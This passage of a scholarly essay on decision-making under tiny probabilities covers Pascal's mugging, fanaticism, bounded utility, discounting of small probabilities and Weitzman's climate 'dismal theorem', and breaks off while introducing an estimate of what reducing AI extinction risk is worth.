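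Yudkowsky argues that the probability falls more slowly than the number of victims grows under the usual formal versions of Occam's razor. One of these, Solomonoff induction, starts each hypothesis at a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The program for the stranger's story is long, but the number of victims adds very little to its length. For illustration, suppose each extra arrow adds 10 bits, which divides the probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The second arrow multiplies the number of victims by about 280 billion, and the third multiplies it by a number too long to write. Even if the rest of the story were far less believable, the expected number of victims would still be enormous. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible is long, and notes that multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3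 still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

Peter de Blanc proved a related result in 2007. Suppose a reasoner gives every computable hypothesis a probability above zero, as Cromwell's rule recommends. If her utilities depend on what she perceives and are unbounded, then none of her acts has a well-defined expected utility.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if you do pay. But this objection works only if the two possibilities cancel out exactly, and people carry out their threats a little more often than they do the opposite. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that followed the formula literally when a person would laugh at the threat. He wouldn't have paid the five dollars himself, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

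Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, told the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal gives one chance in 1,000 to getting 100 livres back but a much lower chance to getting 20,000, so he refuses. The mugger then claims to be a magician who can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal, who values happy days without limit, puts the probability that the mugger can and will keep any such promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives Pascal an expected gain of

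1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal lowered his probability that the mugger would pay as the mugger offered more livres, but he gave every promise of happy days the same probability before he heard the offer. He could have said that the chance of receiving N days fell at least as fast as N rose, but he would have needed a reason, since a magician who can provide 10 quadrillion days might find 1,000 quadrillion no harder. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and tiny but realistic chances of affecting it, so disbelief in magic isn't a complete answer.

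### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas remove the doubt about the stranger's honesty by stating the probabilities in the story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold.

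| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹,⁰⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good such gambles are must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. A reckless theory implies that any sure good is worth less than a tiny chance of some large enough finite good. This is the view that led to infinity obsession, and other philosophers call nearly the same view fanaticism. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and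 B better than C, without A being better than C.

To prove this, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then for some small cut in probability, say 0.1 per cent, a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for it.

1. Start with any payoff x for certain. Some payoff y₁ is large enough that a 0.999 chance of y₁ is better than x.
2. Some y₂ is large enough that a 0.999² chance of y₂ is better than a 0.999 chance of y₁. Continue in the same way.
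3. Choose any probability p above zero. Since 0.999ⁿ eventually falls below p, a finite number of steps brings the probability down to p, if the last cut is made smaller where necessary.
4. If "better than" is transitive, a chance p of the last payoff is better than x for certain. This holds for every x and every p, so the theory is reckless.

The cuts don't have to be equal, and the proof doesn't assume expected utility. Someone who gives up transitivity can accept every trade and still think the first ticket is better than the last. But she would then presumably pay the devil to return the first ticket, and be willing to make the same trades again.

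### The same trades with suffering

Now suppose that you face one day of agony for certain, and that the devil offers a 0.999 chance of 10 days instead, then a 0.999² chance of 100 days, and so on. This time each new ticket looks worse than the one before. If it is, and "worse than" is transitive, the last ticket is worse than the first. You should then accept a certain day of agony to avoid a less than one in 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ days.

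The first ticket could equally be 50 years of agony, or the loss of everything you have. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the general view negative fanaticism. On this view, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite loss so bad that it would be better to suffer the first for certain than to face the second with that probability.

To avoid this conclusion and keep transitivity, you have to refuse to call one of the new tickets worse. For some length of agony, you would then rather face a slightly lower chance of agony a trillion times as long, or of any other finite length. Beckstead and Thomas think this is even less plausible than the corresponding view about happy years, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

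### Putting a ceiling and a floor on utility

With a bounded utility function, a person can calculate exactly when to stop trading. Suppose that n extra years of happy life have a utility of n / (n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A hundred years are worth 0.5, a thousand about 0.91 and 100,000 about 0.999. A person with these utilities takes the devil's first five trades and then stops, with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. They refuse the sixth trade because it would lower the probability by 0.1 per cent when less than 0.1 per cent of the possible utility is left to gain.

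She can also refuse the mugger. If five dollars have a utility of c to her, and no disaster can reduce her utility by more than D, she should refuse whenever the probability that paying helps is below c / D, however many victims the mugger names. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that somebody whose utility has a very high ceiling may still pay. If D is 10³⁰ times c, for example, she will pay even when the chance that paying helps is one in 10²⁰.

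The drawback appears near the bound. The woman with 100,000 years would refuse to lower her probability by a further 0.1 per cent for any number of extra years. Beckstead and Thomas give another example, in which 10¹⁰ happy years bring a person very close to the bound. She has a gamble on a fair coin that gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. She would refuse to exchange it for a gamble that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails.

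Applied to suffering, the same formula makes her take extreme gambles. Suppose n years of agony have a utility of −n / (n + 100). Then, rather than accept 100,000 years of agony for certain, she would take a 99.9 per cent chance of agony of any finite length and a 0.1 per cent chance of no agony. It is hard to believe that she should prefer that gamble.

If the bound applies to the value of the whole world, what we should do here may depend on events far away. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people can't become trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Bounded utility can also favour long shots itself. They describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the bound and further benefits hardly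 count. The utopians may therefore do better with a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than with one that helps everybody if it is false.

Kosonen adds that bounded theories can recommend options that are better for nobody and worse for some people, if an outcome's value depends on the sum of everyone's well-being. Suppose the choice is between giving each of a million people 10 units of well-being for certain and tossing one coin to decide whether they all get 25 units or nothing. The toss gives each person 12.5 units on average. If 10 units each already takes the total close to the ceiling, a bounded theory favours the certain option, even though it gives everyone lower expected well-being.

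### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon defended a similar view in 1777, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. This view is called small-probability discounting, and like a working assumption, it doesn't require certainty. If you treat probabilities below one in a million as zero, you ignore the mugger and stop trading with the devil before the 14,000th trade.

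As with the pile of pills, the rule has trouble when someone can split one risk into many. A laboratory might have a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing a plague, which could be any of 10,000 equally likely strains. If each strain counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and the rule leaves the whole risk out of the calculation.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores only those at each end, up to the threshold probability. The plagues are all at the bad end, and their total probability is one in 1,000, far more than the one in a million that the rule ignores, so they count however finely we divide them.

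Tail discounting still treats probabilities just above and just below its threshold very differently. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. Likewise, a risk to one life just above the threshold outweighs a risk to 10⁸⁰ lives just below it. The rule also gives full weight to small changes in larger probabilities. If a plague already has an even chance of happening, the rule could justify any finite sacrifice to lower that chance by one in a trillion, provided the plague were bad enough.

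Repetition causes trouble too, as it did with Chanel's pills. Suppose that you can earn a dollar by taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that you ignore such risks. If you accept a million times, you will have a million dollars if you live, but your chance of dying along the way is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

You could avoid this by judging the whole series at once, as the engineer did when she added up everything that depended on one map. But then you have to decide which choices belong in the series. The more you include, the fewer risks you can ignore, because many small risks add up to more than one in a million over a lifetime, and almost all of them do over the history of a country.

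A person who discounts small probabilities can also lose money for certain. Kosonen considers this a difficult challenge to discounting, because discounting violates independence. Independence is the axiom that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer any chance of X to the same chance of Y, with everything else equal. An example with invented numbers shows how someone could exploit the violation.

A woman ignores probabilities below one in a million. She has one chance in 10,000 of carrying a gene that gives its carriers a one-in-1,000 chance of sudden death, and she has agreed to pay $1,000 for a cure if a test finds the gene. Before the test, her chance of dying from the gene is one in 10 million, so she ignores it. But she doesn't ignore the one-in-10,000 chance of having to pay, which costs her 10 cents on average. She therefore pays 5 cents to cancel the agreement. If the test then finds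 the gene, her chance of death becomes one in 1,000, and she gladly pays $1,001 for the cure. Compared with keeping the agreement, she is 5 cents worse off if she doesn't carry the gene and $1.05 worse off if she does.

She can escape this version of the trap by foreseeing that she will buy the cure anyway and keeping the original agreement, which is cheaper. Or she could cancel and stick to a plan of going without the cure, but then she would have to refuse it when she knew that her chance of death was one in 1,000.

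### Doubting claims of vast influence

A third response is to make P(N) fall as fast as N rises. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* traces one way of doing this to a comment by the economist Robin Hanson on Yudkowsky's post. If N people exist and one person controls whether they all live, only about one in N people is in that position, so you should divide the probability that you are that person by about N. The expected number of people you save by paying then stops growing with N, and the mugging fails even if utility has no upper limit.

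Yudkowsky objected that this leverage penalty could lead you to reject claims that the evidence makes quite believable. Suppose the stranger threatens 10¹⁰⁰ people, which gives a starting probability of at most one in 10¹⁰⁰. The stranger then splits the sky open and does other things that are 10²⁴ times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. Your probability rises only to at most about one in 10⁷⁶, which satisfies Cromwell's rule because it isn't zero, but is still practically zero despite the evidence.

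The penalty also depends on counting people, so it doesn't apply to Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky considered a more general penalty on hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate. But that would favour the idea that distant galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing.

Even a perfect penalty would solve only the problem of what to believe. A person offered the devil's tickets knows the probabilities and still has to decide whether to exchange them. Doubting the mugger is a good reason to keep your wallet, but it is no help in deciding whether to be fanatical when the odds are as stated.

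### Arguments for being fanatical

The usual defence of maximizing expected utility is that it gives better results in the long run. Kosonen gives a case in which it almost certainly doesn't. Every fifty years Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol, or 10¹⁰⁰, zeros). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terrible pain for the next fifty years. The chance of getting heads even once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. People who maximize expected happiness without limit keep accepting and almost certainly suffer for a billion years, so if fanaticism is right, it needs a defence that doesn't rely on long-run results.

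In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson asks whether to spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life from malaria, or on speculative research with a tiny chance of making vast numbers of blissful lives possible in the distant future. He intuitively favours the nets, but distrusts that intuition. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. This is a good reason not to rely much on a feeling that one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ is worthless. It gives less support to fanaticism, because the judgment that each of the devil's trades is an improvement is also an intuition about enormous numbers.

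Russell sets out the argument that Wilkinson thinks most compelling. It uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If fanaticism is false, there is a safe option and a long shot such that the long shot is not better. But we are also unsure how much good there was in distant times and places, such as the ancient Indus Valley. With the right sort of uncertainty, adding this unknown value to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominate the safe one, so the long shot is now better. Yet if archaeologists could tell us exactly what happened there, we would again deny that the long shot was better, whatever they had found. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to make a judgment today that we know we would withdraw after learning more.

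In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues from what is good for the people at risk. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. You are certain to reach the small island if you try, but have only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one, and you can't try both. If you don't know who lives where, each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Going there gives each of them a 1/5 chance of rescue. Heading for the large island gives each of them a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is better for everyone. Learning who lives where shouldn't change your choice.

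The same reasoning works with n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one. Heading for the large island is better if p × m is greater than n, which is true for any n and any p above zero if m is large enough. Even people who ignore small probabilities when they trade money against safety would surely want the larger of two chances of rescue. This seems a better argument than Wilkinson's, because it doesn't require a view about the Indus Valley. But with only about eight billion people alive, it can't justify letting one person die for a chance of less than one in eight billion of saving everyone else. To justify acting on smaller probabilities, we have to count people who don't exist yet.

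Kowalczyk also explains why someone who accepts the argument might hesitate. Suppose a reliable expert says a donation has one chance in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion lives, but that estimate might be off by one in 100 quadrillion either way. The expected number of lives saved is between 0.25 and 2.25, so donating may or may not be better than saving one life for certain, which accounts for the unease. A person who used the middle of the range, 1.25, would still donate.

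Moral uncertainty can make someone fanatical too. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is true. Suppose that she and each of the theories rank gambles by expected utility, and that she prefers whatever some of the theories favour and none opposes. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, where every weight α is above zero.

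If one of these utilities has no limit, neither does the sum, except in unusual cases where theories cancel each other out. So she must be fanatical if she gives any credence to a fanatical theory. This is the closest that Cromwell's rule comes to requiring extreme sacrifices, but the argument relies on treating uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about the weather. She could instead act on the theory she finds most likely, in which case a tiny credence in a fanatical theory would not affect her choices.

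### Where those principles lead

Russell shows that the premises of Wilkinson's argument contradict each other. If fanaticism is true, we can build a gamble that is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Its payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on grow so fast that a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ is always better than getting xₙ₋₁ for certain. The gamble gives a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on. Whichever payoff a fanatic won, she would want to exchange it for a fresh play. If the payoffs are harms instead, the gamble is worse than every one of its possible outcomes, so any result would be a relief. A fanatic therefore makes judgments that she knows she would withdraw after learning more, and Wilkinson criticizes people who reject fanaticism for doing the same.

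Russell finds a similar conflict in the idea that distant galaxies shouldn't affect our choices. Let W be a gamble that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. X and Y have the same probabilities, but each possible outcome is one life fewer, so W is better than either. If distant lives make no difference, W here and another W in a remote galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But we can link the gambles with a coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y then have the right probabilities, and together they always create the same number of lives as two copies of W.

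Limiting these principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes removes the contradictions, and the limited versions support fanaticism. Russell finds this argument less persuasive, because the reasons for accepting the limited versions seem to support the full ones equally well. I think Russell is right, which leaves neither side with a proof.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, raises a problem for people who reject fanaticism completely. Suppose that a woman always prefers one more happy year, whatever else happens, to moving one millionth of the probability from a bad outcome to a far better one. She begins with 1,000,001 happy years for certain, and someone is about to draw one of a million numbered tickets. Her first swap gives her an extra year in every case except ticket 1, which now gives her only one year. The second swap again adds a year in every case, except that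 ticket 2 now gives her only two years. She prefers each swap to what she had before. After a million swaps, she will get exactly 1,000,000 years whichever ticket is drawn, one year fewer than she began with.

Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid this circle only because neither always favours the sure gain. If the world is very likely to go extremely well, saving one more life adds almost nothing to a utility near its ceiling, but a tiny reduction in the chance of a catastrophe may still add something. So a person with bounded utility may make real sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

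Tarsney recommends a middle position, in which rationality doesn't require preferring either the sure gain or the long shot. The woman may choose either, but her earlier choices limit her later ones. If she has accepted 999,999 swaps, she has come to prefer what she holds to what she started with. She already preferred her starting point to the result of the final swap, so she must refuse that swap. Tarsney doesn't allow her to prefer the sure gain in every such case, because those preferences form the circle. The view fits how people hesitate over long shots, although it gives them little help in deciding.

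Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, proposes keeping the ordinary rules but making exceptions for extreme cases, as a scientist might accept a slightly more complex curve to fit the data. That may be a sensible way to choose a theory, but the exceptions have to start somewhere, and if they start partway through the devil's trades, the theory is timid there or non-transitive.

### What coherence requires

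The standard axioms of expected utility are completeness (any two options are comparable), transitivity, independence and continuity. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, they allow utility to be bounded or unbounded. They imply negative fanaticism only if we add that harms can get worse without limit. We can also derive negative fanaticism without expected utility, by combining transitivity with the premise that a big enough increase in a harm always outweighs some small cut in its probability.

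The axioms rule out fanaticism if they also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. If harms have no limit, a gamble could carry a 1/2 chance of losing 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8 and so on. Each possibility subtracts 1 from the expected utility, so the gamble is worse than any finite loss. Any chance of having to play it is then also worse than any finite loss, which violates continuity. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms imply bounded utility, so a fanatic has to restrict or weaken those axioms.

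The table separates two demands that people easily confuse. The first is that we give up everything to remove any chance, however small, of a particular finite disaster. The second is that for every probability, however small, some finite disaster is bad enough that we should give up everything to remove that chance of it.

| View | Any chance of one particular disaster | Some disaster for every probability |
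|---|---|---|
| Bounded expected utility | No | No |
| Unbounded expected utility | No | Yes |
| Lexical priority for the disaster | Yes | Yes |
| Tail discounting, when removing a whole risk | No | No |
| Tarsney's middle position | Not required | Not required |

Even the fanatic on the second row can therefore refuse to give up everything for a small enough chance of any disaster you name.

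## Climate catastrophe: a model in which society should give up almost everything

A standard formula from economics can also imply that people should give up almost everything to avoid a small risk. The worst outcome in the formula is having nothing left to consume, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an infinite reward or a stranger who keeps adding victims. The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) called this result the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

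### Two possible futures

Let c be society's consumption per person, with 1 as the normal level, and let utility be −1/c. Halving consumption from 1 lowers utility from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers utility to −4. As consumption nears zero, utility falls without limit.

Suppose there is a probability p of a disaster that cuts consumption from 1 to e, and society can pay a share w of its consumption to remove the whole risk. The most it should pay makes the two options equally good:

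−1/(1 − w) = −(1 − p) − p/e.

If p is one in a million, the answer depends on how little the disaster leaves.

| Consumption after the disaster (e) | Most that society should pay |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.000001 | 50% |
| 0.000000001 | 99.9% |

The probability is the same in every row, and the average loss of consumption is never more than a millionth. The share of consumption society should give up approaches 100 per cent as e shrinks because utility, −1/c, falls without limit as c approaches zero. If utility were √c instead, society should never give up more than about 0.0002 per cent, even if the disaster left nothing. With −1/c, the share still shrinks with the probability for any fixed e above zero. If e is 0.000001, lowering the probability from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the share from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

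### How limited data fatten the tail

Weitzman's model has a continuous range of futures instead of two. It concerns how much consumption people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit about two centuries from now.

1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. With utility −1/c, its value, called marginal utility, is 1/c², so people with a tenth of normal consumption value it 100 times as much. More generally, marginal utility is 1/c^η, where η measures aversion to risk.
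2. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Average marginal utility is then exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
3. In fact nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and Weitzman has them start with probabilities that rule out no value of s, however large.
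4. Averaging over all the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.
5. As consumption nears zero, marginal utility now rises faster than the probability falls. The average is infinite, so one more guaranteed unit in the future is worth any amount today.

In step 4, a little doubt about the spread makes a large fall much more likely. If the standard deviation is certainly 1, a fall of 6 has a probability of about one in a billion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the standard deviation is 2, such a fall becomes about 14,000 times as likely. This resembles the argument about the Large Hadron Collider, where most of the risk came from the chance that the experts were wrong.

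In step 5, marginal utility rises faster than the probabilities in the fat tail fall. A fall to a ten-billionth of normal consumption is twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as a fall to a hundred-thousandth, and marginal utility after it is 10 billion times higher. With a fairly small amount of data, the larger fall might be only about 1,000 times less likely. Under a bell curve whose standard deviation is a factor of ten, it would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ times less likely, which would more than offset the higher marginal utility. More data make the fat tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough to offset the rise in marginal utility. Each doubling of the fall on the logarithmic scale divides the probability by roughly the same number, while it multiplies marginal utility by 10¹⁰, then 10²⁰, then 10⁴⁰.

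The theorem therefore needs much more than a probability above zero. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero or one, but this isn't what worries him. A bell curve also gives every fall in consumption some probability, yet it leads to a finite price. The result depends on how fast the probability of a catastrophe declines compared with how fast the harm grows.

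### What an infinite price for one unit means

Even if the first small amount saved is infinitely valuable, people shouldn't necessarily save everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 1 to consume today and can set aside an amount s that will reach the future whatever happens. In the future they will have 1 + s, except that with one chance in a million they will have only s. Utility in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption. If they save nothing, their expected utility is minus infinity. But once they have saved a little, the worst outcome is less bad, and the value of saving more drops quickly. They should set aside about 0.6 per cent of what they have today.

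Economists sometimes conflate the two claims. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, writes that an infinite average marginal utility implies a willingness to sacrifice close to 100 per cent of output. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. He assumes that T degrees of warming reduce consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), and gives T a fat-tailed distribution with a mean of 3°C. With utility −1/c, average marginal utility is infinite, but average utility is only −(1 + 3) = −4. Consuming a quarter of the normal amount with no warming also gives a utility of −4, so society should give up at most 75 per cent of its consumption to prevent all warming. That share is still very large, partly because Pindyck's formula assumes that the first degree of warming halves consumption.

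In Weitzman's model, average utility is minus infinity too if η is above 1, so the price of removing all the uncertainty approaches 100 per cent of consumption. He adds that this doesn't mean we should spend that much on the climate, because no available policy removes all the uncertainty. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, for example, the harm they would do should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence.

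### How fat the climate's tail is

Weitzman's evidence concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Averaging 22 studies, he got a 5 per cent chance of warming above 7°C. After allowing for gases that warmer soils and permafrost would release, he put the chance of more than 10°C at about 5 per cent and of more than 20°C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

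Nordhaus objected to the averaging. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, pooling them gives a margin of error about 18 times smaller than averaging their two margins. Weitzman replied that the 22 studies used different models and methods, so we shouldn't treat them as repeated measurements of one thing. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that the sensitivity can't be much above 12°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, judged that the sensitivity very likely lies between 2 and 5°C, so Weitzman's figures now look too high.

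But limiting how much the world can warm does not limit how much harm the warming does. In Nordhaus's best-known model, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19 per cent. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that if the economy grows by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, this loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. By the model's formula, the world would have to warm by about 200°C to lose 99 per cent of its output. Weitzman contrasts this with a study of heat stress, which found that with 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat would sometimes kill people within about six hours. Nordhaus intended his formula only for small amounts of warming, but nobody knows what should replace it for large ones.

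Nordhaus looked for fat tails in economic history instead. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of the overlapping ten-year periods he examined. Larger falls became rarer quickly enough that average marginal utility would be infinite only if η were about 4 or more, and Weitzman uses 2. This evidence is useful for judging wars and collapses in single countries, but weaker for a disaster that strikes every country at once, when none could send help. Records of past declines also cannot include one that killed everybody.

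Waiting to see how bad things get is risky too, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. Weitzman cites calculations that if its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization.

Later economists have put extreme outcomes into numerical models. *A tale of tails* (2011) adapts one such model to allow thin, intermediate or fat tails for both climate sensitivity and the damage from warming. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes around half or more of the expected loss of welfare to outcomes that the IPCC calls "extremely unlikely" (a probability of 5 per cent or less). Most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely in this sense. Unlikely outcomes can therefore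 account for much of the expected loss from climate change without making that loss infinite.

### Where utility should stop falling

Nordhaus's main objection to the theorem is that it assumes utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose we could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If a hit would reduce consumption to zero, a utility function like −1/c, where c is consumption, implies that we should pay even if the probability of a hit were 10^−1,000,000. He thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

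There is a good reason to agree with him. The infinite value in Weitzman's model depends on differences such as the one between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-billionth of normal consumption. For someone who lives on $50,000 a year, a hundred-thousandth is 50 cents. Everyone would starve long before consumption fell that low, so a further fall couldn't hurt anyone.

Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat but puts a limit on marginal utility. He compares a fat-tailed distribution with a thin-tailed one, both of which give warming above 4.5°C a probability of about 10 per cent. The probability of warming above 10°C is 4.1 per cent with the fat tail and 0.7 per cent with the thin one. We can use his formulas to calculate the average value of one more unit of consumption if marginal utility stops rising once a given share of consumption has been lost. A value of 1 means that the unit is worth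 the same as it would be without warming.

| Loss at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first row the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, because it gives moderate warming a higher probability. Pindyck concludes that we can learn little about policy just from knowing whether a tail is fat. But the lower rows support Weitzman, who calls infinity "a side show" and says the real problem is that the answer depends on how we cut off the tail. Moving the limit from a 95 to a 99.9 per cent loss does not visibly change the thin-tailed figure but multiplies the fat-tailed one by 14.

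Weitzman also argues that someone who can't decide between the two kinds of model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner whose advisers disagree about fire insurance shouldn't toss a coin. With the limit at 99.9 per cent and an even chance of each distribution, the average is about 155, about half the fat tail's 298 but 12 times the thin tail's 13. But this argument favours whoever proposes the most extreme model. Without a limit on marginal utility, even a one-in-a-million chance that the fat-tailed model is right makes the average infinite.

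### Whether the value of a life can set the limit

Weitzman's own limit is a level of consumption below which people die and utility falls no further. He sets it using the value of a statistical life, which is about 100 times a year's consumption per person. If λ is that multiple and utility is based on −1/c, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1 per cent of normal consumption when λ is 100. The most that society should pay to remove a probability p of falling to the floor is then

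w = pλ / (1 + pλ).

For a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5 per cent, this comes to 33 per cent of consumption. But Weitzman thinks λ should be higher for the end of civilization than for one person's death. He tries 1,000, which raises the figure to 83 per cent. With 10,000 it would be 98 per cent.

The choice of time period matters as much as the choice of λ. The figure of 100 is the value of a life divided by one year's consumption, so the 33 per cent is also a share of one year's consumption. If people instead pay out of 40 years' consumption, the same value of life is only 2.5 times the total, and the formula gives 1.2 per cent. With λ at 1,000, the same change lowers the share from 83 per cent to 11 per cent. Weitzman's model has only two periods, with the second about two centuries away, so it gives no clear reason to measure the value of a life against a single year's consumption.

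His 2011 article made a simpler calculation. At 800 parts per million of greenhouse gases, he put the chance of eventually reaching 10°C of warming at about one in 20. If that meant the death of humanity and a life is worth 200 years' income, each person should pay about ten years' income to avoid it. He admits that the calculation has many serious flaws. The disaster would be centuries away, which lowers the amount worth paying, but it would kill everyone rather than one person, which raises it.

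Some limit is reasonable, because people do accept small risks of death, such as those from taking the pill. The level of the limit is harder to defend. Studies of wages and safety equipment measure what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which tells us little about the value of future generations or of civilization. At a probability of 0.5 per cent, the choice of λ largely determines how much society should give up. At much smaller probabilities, λ has to be extreme to have the same effect, because under the formula society should give up half of its consumption only when λ is 1/p. At one chance in a million, that requires a λ of a million, and with λ at 1,000 society should give up only 0.1 per cent.

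Limiting each person's utility may not be enough, because we also have to combine people's utilities into a measure of how well society is doing. The economist Antony Millner shows that some ways of doing this make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even though it is only finitely bad for every person in it. For example, suppose each person's utility lies between 0 and 1, and we rank outcomes by the logarithm of the average. As everyone's utility approaches 0, the logarithm falls without limit. Millner also argues that the usual measures in climate economics work badly for catastrophes that change the number of people, and he proposes one that gives catastrophes less weight. Whether a smaller population is worse in itself is a moral question that we can't settle with climate data.

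Even if we agreed on a limit, we couldn't decide how much to spend on one risk by considering it alone. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, including climate change, nuclear terrorism and a deadly virus. If each were the only danger, society might pay 10 per cent of its output to avoid it, but it can't spend 120 per cent on all of them. The most it would pay to avoid each one must therefore fall when it considers them together. Weitzman replies that other dangers are no reason to ignore climate change, which he thinks is more worrying than most of them. That may justify giving it a larger share of the money, but every other danger society could reduce is a reason not to spend everything on the climate.

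## Extinction by AI: what a risk of one per cent is worth

Weitzman's model produced enormous prices because it let utility fall without limit. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gets a large price from the ordinary value of a life, because he starts with a much higher probability. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a 1 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade or two. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

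$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000

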